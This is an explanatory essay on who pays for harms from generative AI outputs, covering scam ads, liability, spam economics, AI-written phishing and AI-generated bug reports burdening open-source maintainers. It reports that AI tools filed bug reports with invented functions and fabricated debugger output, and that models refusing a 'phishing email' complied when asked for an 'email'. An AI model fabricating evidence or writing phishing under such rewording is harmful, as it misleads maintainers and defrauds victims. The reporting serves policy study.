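# Who pays for harm done by AI outputs, and how that shapes developers' incentives

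## Who is involved and what the costs are

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to an instruction, or prompt. Some of these outputs cause people to lose money, time or reputation. For example, a fake advertisement can cheat a shopper out of their savings, and a fabricated nude photograph can harm its subject for years. Many of the people harmed never bought anything from the company that trained the model, and often they cannot name it.

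Who pays for harm done by AI outputs is partly a matter of fairness. It also affects how much care companies put into their models, because a company has much less reason to prevent damage it doesn't have to pay for. Lawmakers are already working on AI in general. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law.

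### A fake robe and the people behind it

Before Black Friday 2026, video ads for heated, lavishly decorated robes ran on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the news agency AFP reported in *Fake gifts, real losses as AI ads proliferate* (2026). Sellers had used AI to make convincing demonstrations of products that did not exist or looked nothing like what buyers received. Tia Evans, a regular online shopper, saw one robe so often that she took the risk and ordered four, for more than $200. Soon afterwards the shop's website went offline and the seller stopped answering. Some ads falsely implied that the fashion chain H&M stocked the robes, and customers came to H&M asking for them.

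The first party involved in such a video is the developer, the company or group that trains a generative model and releases it or sells access to it. AFP did not identify the model behind the robe ads, but Google's video model gives an example of current prices. Adi (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing*, calculates that it costs about $0.10 per second at 720p, so a ten-second clip brings in roughly a dollar. Whoever orders a clip this way has a contract with Google, which is paid the same amount whether or not the robe is real.

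If the maker of the ad uses an app instead, the app comes from a deployer, a business that builds a model into its own product or service. The deployer pays the developer and charges its own customers. In the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, for example, the deployer is the customer. It is solely responsible for its use of the outputs and for judging their accuracy, while OpenAI supplies the service largely "as is". If an outsider brings a claim over the customer's application or content, the customer must indemnify OpenAI by paying the damages and legal costs. Each side's total liability is capped at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, but the cap does not apply to indemnities. The agreement binds only the companies that signed it, so a shopper can still sue either one. The indemnity then determines which one ultimately pays, provided the customer still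 has money.

The user is the person who prompts the model or sets an agent to work. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory* follows Harry Chang, a New Zealander who explained his method in a YouTube video in February 2026. He was promoting a real product, a supplement from a brand named Rosabella. Chang copied a script from another account and generated one woman in Google's Veo 3 and a second in a tool named HeyGen. He then gave the speaker a voice from ElevenLabs and synchronised everything in the editing program CapCut. TikTok users watched the result 1.3 million times, and his commissions on the resulting sales apparently ran to tens of thousands of dollars. The trade continues because a clip that costs a few dollars to make can earn commissions of that size. A user like Chang has agreements with both the toolmakers and the programme that pays him per sale.

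The video then reaches a receiving platform, which is a service or community where AI output arrives even though the platform didn't buy the model. A social network has contracts with advertisers, who pay it, and with viewers, who mostly do not. Stanciuc (2026), in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*, reports internal projections that about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue, some $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The figure includes ads made without AI. Meta has called the original Reuters reporting on the documents selective and says it fights fraud aggressively. The company promises viewers rather little. It argued, when asking a court to dismiss a suit over scam ads, that its terms of service contain no promise to keep users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

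One firm can hold several of these positions at once, which makes it harder to say who should pay. TikTok offers sellers its own AI video maker and allows fully AI-made clips if they carry a disclosure tag and avoid false claims, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop is filling with AI-generated product videos and avatars* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. Rhode Island alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers, and the *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), from another suit against the company, contains a similar allegation. If the allegations are true, Meta was acting as a toolmaker as well as a host.

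Evans, at the end of the chain, had contracts with her bank, the networks that showed her the ad, and a shop that has vanished, but none with the developer. H&M had no contract with anyone over the robe but still had to answer the enquiries.

### What counts as AI output harm

An AI output harm is a loss caused by what a generative model produces, rather than by training or powering the model. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly limit their survey to harms from using AI, leaving out harms from creating it. An external cost, a related concept, is a cost of an activity that falls on someone who neither carries out the activity nor agreed to bear the cost. The two overlap but are not the same.

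Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a rash, gets a confident false answer and delays seeing a doctor. His injury is an AI output harm, but it is hard to call it an external cost. He asked the question and accepted the terms of service, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a notice that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Few people read such terms, so it is doubtful how far they agree to them. Still, he is a customer who can leave, which gives him leverage over the developer that Evans lacks. If a clinic relies on the same answer and a patient is harmed, the cost is external, because the patient did not use the chatbot.

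A correct AI output can also impose a loss. Suppose an AI agent reports a real security flaw to a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software, and she spends a day confirming and repairing it. The report is useful, but she never offered that day, and most of the benefit goes to the people who use the software. Her lost day is an external cost. Unless the repair is worth a day to her personally, the lost day is also an AI output harm, even though the world as a whole is better off. Cases like hers support paying maintainers rather than stopping the reports.

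The definition excludes copyright in training data because when a developer copies a novelist's books to train a model, any wrong is complete before the model produces a sentence. If the model later reproduces a chapter on request, that copy is an output, and the definition includes the novelist's loss from it. Contracts already make special provision for this kind of output. OpenAI promises its API and enterprise customers to cover claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions that include trademark claims over a customer's commercial use of the output. A customer who had put H&M's name on a fake robe would therefore not be covered.

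### Five kinds of cost

Harmful output leads to spending at several points, and different people usually do the spending.

| Kind of cost | What it covers | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Testing a model, training it to refuse, filtering requests, screening customers | Developer and deployer |
| Detection | Finding the harmful item among the harmless ones | Receiving platform, then whoever meets the items it missed |
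| Clean-up | Removing the item and undoing its effects | Platform, victim, and any organisation whose name the item abused |
| Compensation | Money that reaches the victim afterwards | Banks and card issuers, marketplaces with a refund policy, now and then a losing defendant |
| Loss nobody makes good | Whatever remains | Victim |

Detection can be a large operation. TikTok rejected 1.4 million seller applications in the first half of 2025 and kept more than 70 million products off its shop, according to EMARKETER. These are the company's own totals and cover every kind of rule-breaking. Volunteers do some of the work. Maggie McGaugh, a content creator in Dallas, orders goods advertised with AI and films herself unpacking them to show what she receives. She buys mainly through the marketplace Temu because it refunds customers when nothing arrives.

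Clean-up is less visible because it mostly takes people's time. H&M's staff had to deal with requests for a robe the company never sold. Another shopper, Michelle Richard, got a proper reply about her order only after complaining to her credit card company. Other buyers told AFP that someone had used their card details on gambling websites.

Compensation moves a loss from one person to another without reducing it. If Evans's bank refunds her, someone else in the payment system is $200 worse off. The total should therefore count the $200 once and add the staff time spent on the refund. According to AFP, Evans has neither the robes nor her money, and her dispute is still open at the bank.

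Losses that nobody compensates are probably the hardest to measure. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that people with small losses seldom find it worth going to court, even when the total is large. In an October 2026 survey, 43% of Americans said that AI-generated ads had duped them, which suggests a very large number of small losses, though respondents cannot always know which ads were AI-made. Lost sales and lost trust are also hard to measure. Creators who demonstrate real products complain that AI clips take their sales. Humann, which makes beet supplements, argues in a lawsuit against the company behind Rosabella that the company's AI-generated "doctors" undermine confidence in every beet product. The defendant responds that nothing shows it induced the creators to make those claims.

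### How much prevention a developer will buy

Of the five kinds, prevention is the one that the developer controls most directly, and its incentive to pay for it is weak when the other four fall on other people. Suppose that a safeguard would cost the developer an amount C and would avert losses of L, counting everybody's losses together. Suppose also that the developer expects to bear a share s of those losses itself, through damages, refunds or customers who leave in disgust. A developer that maximises profit adopts the safeguard only if

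C < s × L

A safeguard is worth having for society as a whole when it costs less than the loss it prevents, but a developer will not buy it if it costs more than the share of that loss the developer expects to bear. For example, a hypothetical filter might cost $1 million and prevent $10 million of fraud. A developer that expects to bear 5% of the loss would save only $500,000, so it would not buy the filter unless its share rose above 10%.

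C includes both engineers' salaries and the business lost when a stricter model turns away honest customers. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that heavy restrictions can make models so cautious that they lose much of their usefulness. So even a developer that bore every loss would rightly tolerate some harm. L is uncertain because nobody knows how many clips end in a loss like Evans's. At a dollar a clip, one such loss for every 200 clips would equal the developer's entire revenue from them, though the scammer's gain also counts as private gain. The higher the ratio of external cost to private gain, the more wasteful the activity.

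The inequality describes only financial incentives, but developers also employ people with consciences. Customers will pay for some safeguards. A bank, for example, will pay extra for a customer chatbot that does not invent interest rates. One would therefore expect developers to work harder to prevent errors that hurt their customers than harms to strangers. An indemnity like the one in OpenAI's agreement lowers s. It is a form of pass-through, the shifting of a legal cost to a trading partner through prices or contract terms.

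The law can raise s through two main rules, which work differently. Under negligence, a party is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. The victim has to show how the party failed to take that care, and Curl and Rozenshtein list the meaning of "reasonable care" for AI among the difficult open questions. This rule gives a developer a legal reason to spend enough on care to meet the standard, but little reason to spend more.

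Under strict liability, a party is liable for the harm whether or not it took care, though the victim still has to prove who caused the loss. For every loss that victims can trace and bring to court, s moves towards one.

Both rules are harder to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters (the numbers set by training) and run or modify them outside the developer's control. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, observe that outsiders can alter such a model more deeply than a closed one and that its developer is less likely to oversee what they do. If the robe seller had used one on his own computer, the developer would have had no account to close and no record that the video existed.

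## External costs: the lesson of email spam

Email had many senders whom nobody could trace or bill long before anyone could download a generative model. Economists and computer scientists have measured what spammers earn and what spam costs other people.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year in technology and time spent on the messages that reached them. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, so other people lost roughly $100 for every dollar that spam earned. In a working-paper version, Reiley and Rao (2012) calculated that this ratio of external cost to private gain was at least 100 times that of car pollution and three times that of car theft. Driving and car theft at least give someone the use of a car, whereas nobody benefits from the time people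 spend deleting spam.

The ratio is rough. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference puts the spammers' gain at around $300 million, which would cut the ratio to about 67. But Rao and Reiley compared American costs with worldwide revenue, so including other countries' costs would raise it.

### How few sales a campaign needs

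In spring 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers, that its operators used to send spam. They altered the links in some outgoing messages so that anyone who clicked landed on a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy site. In 26 days, Storm sent 347.6 million of these messages. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million, the site received 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors tried to buy something. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages, and the 28 orders totaled $2,731.88.

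A message pays for itself when

c < p × m

where c is the cost of sending it, p is the chance that it produces a sale, and m is what the sender earns per sale. An order averaged just under $100. If the spammer kept half, as the team assumed, each message earned about $0.000004, or $4 per million. Spam delivery reportedly sold for a little under $80 per million at the time. A spammer who paid that price would have needed roughly 570 sales to break even, and this campaign made 28.

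The team suspected that Storm's owners were advertising for themselves, and guessed that this cost as much as two or three good programmers. Scaled up to the whole botnet, the campaign would have sold about $3.5 million of pills a year, or some 36,000 orders. If the programmers cost $500,000 a year in total, covering that would have taken about 10,000 orders and more than 100 billion messages. The team warned against applying one botnet's figures to others, but a business like this survives only while sending is almost free.

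### Why charging the sender failed

With margins that thin, a small charge on senders looked like an obvious solution. A tenth of a cent per message comes to $1,000 per million, about 250 times what Storm's messages earned, while someone who writes twenty emails a day would pay two cents a day.

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 requiring senders to spend computing time instead of money, and Adam Back built a working version, Hashcash, in 1997. Before sending an email, the sender's computer has to find a number that, combined with the recipient's address and the date, makes a hash function (a formula that scrambles its input unpredictably) return a value starting with 20 zero bits. The computer can only find this number by trial and error, which takes about a million tries (2²⁰) on average. The recipient's computer can check the number with a single calculation.

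But spammers were using other people's computers. About 76,000 hijacked machines connected to the part of Storm that the team was watching. If each stamp took one second to compute, those machines together could have stamped all 470 million messages in the experiment in less than two hours. A stamp that took long enough to hinder a botnet would also have stopped charities and hobby mailing lists from writing to their members. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton reached much the same conclusion from their own figures in 2004.

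Postage paid in money had a different problem. A provider that refused unstamped mail would have lost most of its customers' legitimate mail until nearly every other provider had adopted stamps. Goodmail, which worked with AOL and Yahoo from 2006, therefore made its stamps optional, so spammers never had to buy them. Companies could pay up to a cent per message to have their mail delivered past the filters. Campaigners attacked the scheme as an email tax, and Goodmail closed in 2011.

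The US Congress tried to curb spam with the CAN-SPAM Act, in force since January 2004. The Act allows unsolicited commercial email as long as the sender doesn't disguise its origin, uses an honest subject line, gives a postal address and lets people opt out. It also overrode stricter state laws, including a California law that would have required consent. Regulators, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue under the Act, but ordinary recipients cannot. Criminals mostly ignored it, though honest marketers complied. In 2008 Facebook used the Act to win an $873 million judgment against a Canadian spammer, who later went bankrupt. He was judgment-proof, meaning he could not pay the full damages a court could award.

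### Why filtering won, and what senders now have to do

A mailbox provider could install a spam filter without agreement from other providers, and its own customers benefited immediately. Filters also improve with scale, because a provider that receives billions of messages detects new spam campaigns early. Reiley and Rao argue that these economies of scale helped concentrate email in a few large companies. The advantage seems to persist, since Microsoft (2026) found in its own benchmarking that other vendors' security products added an average of only 0.29% to the malicious mail its Defender product caught.

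Gmail's filters stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware and block nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Up to about 15 million a day could still get through. Google pays for the filtering and recovers the money from advertisers and subscribers, so spammers pay nothing towards it.

Google then moved part of the cost back to senders. Since 2024, anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses has had to prove who they are. A domain owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (SPF), signs each message cryptographically (DKIM), and publishes a policy that tells receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks (DMARC). Bulk senders must also offer one-click unsubscribing and keep spam complaints below 0.3% (Lilley, 2025). Gmail at first slowed down mail that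 broke the rules, and in November 2025 it began rejecting it.

Google reported 65% fewer unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. These figures measure authentication rather than spam, and a spammer can authenticate a domain the day he buys it. The rules tie each message to a domain whose reputation can suffer. Google could impose them alone because few businesses can do without access to Gmail users, an advantage that promoters of email postage never had.

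### What AI has done for spammers

Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda ran three AI-text detectors, calibrated on mail from before ChatGPT, over hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. They estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of the spam and 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve the quality of their emails rather than to change strategy. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that attackers seem to test different wordings, as marketers do. They would presumably have sent much of this spam without AI, though with worse grammar.

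AI makes a bigger difference to spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to one person. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a trial in which 101 volunteers each received one of four kinds of email. Ordinary spam got 12% of its recipients to click. Emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote after an automated search for information about each person got 54%, the same as emails by human experts. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) gives the same two figures as a general finding about criminals, although each group in the trial had only about 25 people.

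Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested about 7,700 people at a university and found a smaller effect (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*).

| Email | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by people | 100 | 24.2% |

The people wrote much better personalised emails than the models did, but they needed nearly 12 hours to write 100. The models produced 4,010 for about $120, or $0.03 each.

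The 2024 researchers counted another cent per message for new domain names, because filters soon block a domain that sends too much. Filtering has therefore produced a kind of postage after all, at about 2,500 times what a Storm message earned, though the domain seller collects it. Targeted phishing can earn enough to cover this cost. The researchers used an industry estimate of $136 for the average loss in a successful attack, which falls on the victim or on a bank that reimburses them. At four cents per message, one victim in 3,400 recipients covers the running costs. If 10% of recipients click, one in 340 of those who click must become a victim. The researchers' most pessimistic assumption, taken from ordinary online marketing, was about one in 167. The running costs exclude an estimated $16,120 to build the tool, and the researchers did not count the work of turning a click into money.

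### What AI has done for filters

Language models can detect phishing emails as well as write them. In a 2024 study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught about 97% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged no legitimate ones, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to rule out an error rate of 10%. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless English emails, GPT-4o 10.0% and Grok-3 24.1%. Claude's rate rose to 30.6% for emails in Bangla. Even at 2.4%, an office worker who gets 100 genuine emails a day would have two or three wrongly flagged.

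Running a model on every email would also be expensive. At a hypothetical hundredth of a cent per message, reading the 15 billion emails that Gmail blocks each day would cost $1.5 million a day. It makes more sense to remove most of the mail with cheap checks on the sender and run the model only on the doubtful cases that remain. But personalised phishing can get past the cheap checks. The university's commercial filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues exposed to it. They note that a filter could have looked for the sender names they reused, once somebody had noticed the campaign.

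### The developer's share

AI may write half of all spam, but that doesn't make developers responsible for half of its cost. A safeguard is worth only the losses it prevents, which depend on what the spammer would have sent without the model. For generic mail, the field trial suggests that recipients would have clicked about as often without the model. For personalised mail, roughly six in ten clicks would not have happened without it, if the attacker would otherwise have sent generic messages.

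Most phishing emails also need a website to complete the theft after the victim clicks. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, classified 2.9 million phishing emails and found that 73% asked the victim to follow a link. Criminals can rent these websites too. Tycoon2FA, a subscription service that steals login sessions despite two-factor authentication, accounted at its peak for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked each month. After Microsoft and its partners seized 330 of the service's domains in early 2026, Microsoft reported lasting declines in several major phishing techniques.

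Refusing to write the email is a weak safeguard. Most of the models in the 2024 trial declined to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers asked for an "email". A model that refused both would be useless to people sending legitimate invitations. A company that hosts its own model can more usefully watch for accounts that compile profiles of hundreds of employees at one firm, and close them. The attacker can then switch to a free open-weight model, so closing the account prevents only the extra harm that the company's model would have done compared with the open-weight one.

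Czybik and colleagues used only open-weight models on a single graphics card. A fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote their emails, and models from Meta and DeepSeek did the research. Microsoft also runs one of the world's largest mailbox services, so it bears some of the cost when criminals misuse Phi-4. But withdrawing the model would hardly reduce its filtering costs, because attackers would switch to another. Withdrawing any other single open-weight model would make just as little difference, yet together the developers have made personalised phishing cheap. A rule that charged each developer only for the harm it could have prevented alone would charge them all close to nothing.

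One response is to tax the activity rather than look for the responsible AI model. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which cheaper AI cuts the cost of bad content more than the cost of good content, so bad content multiplies and welfare falls. It recommends taxes, provenance standards and duties on platforms. In its equations, cheaper AI does not reduce the platform's cost of moderation. Email suggests that it can, at least for providers as large as Google, but the volunteers who review code for free software projects have no such provider to filter submissions for them.

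## Cheap to produce, costly to check: AI-generated code and bug reports

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, use and change for free. The maintainers who run a project often work on it in their spare time. Strangers can send them bug reports and pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a maintainer reads and then merges or rejects. Maintainers can't safely filter these by sender, as Gmail can with most spam, because they might discard a report of a real security hole. Someone has to work through the text and the code.

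The checking cost of an output is the time and money it takes to decide whether the output is true, safe, lawful or useful. In software, this can be hundreds of times the cost of producing the output. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, quoted an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 in model fees and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, checking them cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan, not including any repairs.

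A company that scans its own application pays for both the scan and the work of checking the results, so it can decide that the scan isn't worth it. Someone who scans an open-source project and sends in the results pays only the $315 for the scan and leaves the checking to the project's maintainers.

### How the queue fills

Suppose a project receives r reports a month, each report takes h hours to check, and the maintainers have H hours to spare. The queue grows whenever

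r × h > H

Handling 70 reports a month at four hours each takes 280 hours. If the maintainers have 160 hours a month between them, they handle 40 reports and leave 30. After six months, 180 reports are waiting, which would take more than four months to clear even if no more arrived.

The inequality doesn't include the quality of the reports. Even if every report were true, the maintainers would still need 280 hours to check them, plus time to make the repairs. Quality affects how many real flaws they find in that time. If a share p of the reports is real, finding each real flaw takes h/p hours. At four hours per report, that is 40 hours per flaw when one report in ten is real and eight hours when half are.

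### curl: from false reports to accurate ones

curl transfers data over the internet, and Stenberg estimates that its code runs in some thirty billion installations, including phones, cars and televisions. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders who found security flaws. About one report in six described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell to between one in 20 and one in 30, according to Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*.

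One false report that Stenberg analyzes in his talk named a function that does not exist and described a crash that does not happen, with made-up output from a debugging tool as evidence. The sender had presumably not tried to reproduce the crash, so the curl team had to. People who took more care got better results from AI at the time. According to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 17, 2025, the companies ZeroPath and Aisle had used their own AI tools to list 809 possible problems in curl, and about 15% proved real. That still meant checking almost 700 that were not real problems.

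In January 2026 Stenberg announced on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the payments would stop at the end of the month. He hoped this would reduce what *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls "terror reporting". The project moved its security reports to GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, but decided within weeks that this had been a mistake. On March 1 it returned to HackerOne, still without payments, as Stenberg explained at the time.

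The made-up reports then almost disappeared, while the total number of reports kept rising. By late April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15 to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities. In *The pressure*, a post from May, Stenberg put the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The last column of this table assumes that every report takes four hours to check.

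| Period | Reports compared with 2024 | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | Checking hours per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | About 1 in 6 | 24 |
| 2025, at its worst | 2 to 2.5 times | 1 in 20 to 1 in 30 | 80 to 120 |
| Spring 2026 | 4 to 5 times | 15–16% | About 26 |

On these figures, the hours spent per real flaw returned to their level before the false reports, but the total hours were four or five times higher.

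Better models seem a likelier cause of the improved reports than the end of the bounty. Almost every report still involved AI, and the number of reports did not drop when the payments stopped, as it should have if money had been the main attraction. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, and it is unlikely that they had all just cancelled a bounty.

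### Why accurate reports cost more

Four hours is probably too low for the newer reports. In his October slides, Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days and says the better ones take longer. The team can close a false report once someone notices that the function in question doesn't exist. If the report is true, the team has to judge how serious the flaw is, find out when it entered the code, write a fix, which is usually quick, and a public advisory, and discuss all of it with the reporter.

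AI-written reports are also too long, running to hundreds of lines and repeating themselves, and the models are still poor at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. The reports do usually include a working demonstration of the problem, which used to be one of the hardest parts of the reporter's job. The recipient can verify a demonstration quickly, as with the stamps that Hashcash wanted email senders to compute. Demonstrations stop people from reporting crashes that never happen, but they no longer limit how many real crashes people report, because producing a demonstration now takes a prompt or two.

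By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, against the 50 or so that Stenberg had predicted in April. The June release fixed 18, a record at the time, according to his letter of June 26, and the October release fixed 22. Six people do this work. The post *curl 8.23.0* (2026) describes membership of the security team as an unpaid volunteer role, though customers with support contracts make it possible for Stenberg to work on curl full time. In May he wrote that the reports took up almost all his days and that his wife had, for the first time, expressed concern about his hours.

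In July the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg ignored one that arrived anyway by private email. The maintainers went back to features and documentation they had neglected for months. Stenberg had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, which might have led worried companies to buy a contract, but none did. He concluded that commercial users were not worried.

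Ignoring the reports permanently would be harder. If curl rejects a report, the reporter can appeal. If the flaw is real, another body will add it to the CVE list, a public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and curl will have to deal with it anyway. Attackers can also run the same tools. So since October 26 curl has asked reporters to post less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. But this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws before users install the fix.

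### A developer's own reports

AI developers have started sending bug reports themselves. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model scanned 178,000 lines of curl's code and found one minor vulnerability, according to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) and the posts after it. In the autumn, curl joined OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic scans important open-source projects on its own machines. The first email, on November 5, reported 45 vulnerabilities.

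The curl team went through all 45 over the following days. It confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 identified a real problem, but no user had ever run into most of them. Some of the suggested repairs were almost exactly right, though more often a person had to work out the fix. Eleven bugs were still open when Stenberg wrote up the results on his blog, and he was thinking of leaving the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

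The same scanner had earlier found curl's worst flaw in a long time. An Anthropic researcher reported it on September 15, and curl shortened its release cycle by two weeks to get the fix out. One discovery like that may well be worth a few hundred hours of checking, so Anthropic's reports differ from spam. But six people do the checking that makes curl safer for billions of users. Anthropic pays for the computing and has no financial reason to hold back a finding that will take up a day of the team's time, unless the team leaves the programme.

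Aisle has contributed more of the repair work. Its tools and engineers have found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group, and its employees have written several dozen changes to the code. Stenberg reports only good experiences with the company.

### The rest of the 2026 wave

Duplicates are a bigger problem in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Different people ran the same AI tools on the same code and sent the same bugs to the kernel's private security list. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May that this had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable" (quoted in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026). All of those reports may have been accurate, but the second and third reports of a bug add almost nothing and still take time to recognise as duplicates. Because the list is private,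 reporters can't see that someone else has already reported the bug. The kernel project now directs such reports away from the list.

Large companies have faced the same surge with paid staff. Stenberg notes in his slides that in spring 2026 Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities, Microsoft a near-record 167, and Chrome 127, up from 30. These bugs already existed, as he points out, and fixing them is good. But the number of open-source maintainers is not growing nearly as fast.

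In the week of October 19, a large share of the world's websites went down because of trouble with the programming language PHP, which nearly 70% of websites use. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, an article for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Quintin (2026) points out that a few volunteers maintain PHP in their free time. Facebook, Wikipedia and Etsy all use PHP or started on it. Quintin wants companies to contribute money and people. Those who benefit from repairs would then bear the cost, but those who generate the bug reports still would not.

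### What four studies of pull requests found

Projects record and count security reports, so a surge is easy to notice. The increase in ordinary pull requests due to AI is harder to measure, because contributors don't have to declare how they wrote their code.

Afroz and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million pull requests made to 294 popular GitHub projects from 2023 to 2025, excluding those from accounts marked as bots. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly pattern of 2023 and 2024 and projected it into 2025 to estimate what would have happened without the surge in AI use. The actual number of pull requests was 6.8% above the projection, about 520 extra a week. The share that maintainers merged fell by only 1% overall, but among people who contributed to a project just once it fell by 18%, from roughly 50% to roughly 40%.

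The study has no comparison group of projects unaffected by AI, so its numbers also reflect everything else that changed in 2025. It doesn't identify which pull requests involved AI either. The drop in merges could equally come from maintainers becoming more suspicious of strangers or from strangers becoming more careless. The results for bug reports and other issues are weaker still. Their number fell by 8%, contrary to the hypothesis, and the same method also found an "effect" on them when the change was assumed to have come a year earlier.

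In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) looked for pull requests that maintainers had explicitly criticized as AI-generated. They searched 10,000 mature, popular projects for pull requests whose title or label mentioned "slop" or a similar term, then removed false matches by hand, which left 1,786. Maintainers merged 11 of them and usually closed the rest within about six hours. The monthly number of these pull requests rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July.

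These 1,786 pull requests came from only 76 of the 10,000 projects, and two projects accounted for 42% of them. The researchers treat their count as a lower bound, since many maintainers will close a bad pull request without labelling it, so slop may be less rare than these figures suggest. Labelled cases are probably also among the quickest to deal with. The median one changed 37 lines and drew a single comment. A long, plausible submission that takes three evenings to understand would be more likely to be recorded as an ordinary rejection. Some labels may also be wrong, since in 117 cases the maintainer's only reason was that the code looked AI-made.

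Respondents to a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers gave a far higher figure, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). They estimated that about one pull request in four is low-quality or AI-generated, and nearly one in three on projects with more than 50 contributors. The estimate combines good code written with AI and bad code from any source, so it is a poor measure of how much slop there is. It also relies on the memory of people who, on the large projects, name burnout as their main worry. The survey is more useful on what maintainers do. About a third of projects have a policy that allows AI-assisted code, one in ten bans it, and three in four maintainers use AI to help vet submissions.

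The fourth study, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, University of Saskatchewan, 2026), surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries on how they decide which code deserves their review time. Most did not reject AI-written code on principle. They wanted a limited change with a stated reason, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these are missing, the reviewer inherits work that the researchers call "reviewability debt". Respondents said what they would do in imagined situations, and they may act differently when they have many pull requests to review. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of almost 280,000 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

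The study of 294 projects gives the best evidence of the four that the burden has grown. It found modest growth, but its data end in December 2025, and the count of labelled slop suggests that most of the increase came later.

### Is it a tragedy of the commons?

Baltes and colleagues use Garrett Hardin's 1968 story of a shared pasture to explain the problem. Each herder gains the full value of an extra cow, while everyone shares the damage to the grass, so all of them add cows until the pasture is ruined. In software, the shared resource is reviewers' time. A contributor who submits unchecked AI code gets the credit quickly, while others have to check it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that avoided Hardin's outcome by making and enforcing their own rules, and Baltes and colleagues adapt her principles to software. They recommend that projects state what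 evidence a contribution needs before anyone reads it, ask for more evidence where the risk is higher, and restrict people who repeatedly break the rules.

The analogy fits one-time contributors poorly. Hardin's herders need the pasture next year, whereas a student who wants one merged change for a CV may never come back. For him, reviewers' time is more like a river that he pollutes from upstream, and rules that rely on reputation won't affect him much. But figures from Afroz and colleagues suggest that such strangers are the smaller part of the problem. Only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week came from one-time contributors. The rest came from people who had contributed to the same project more than once and who have something to lose there.

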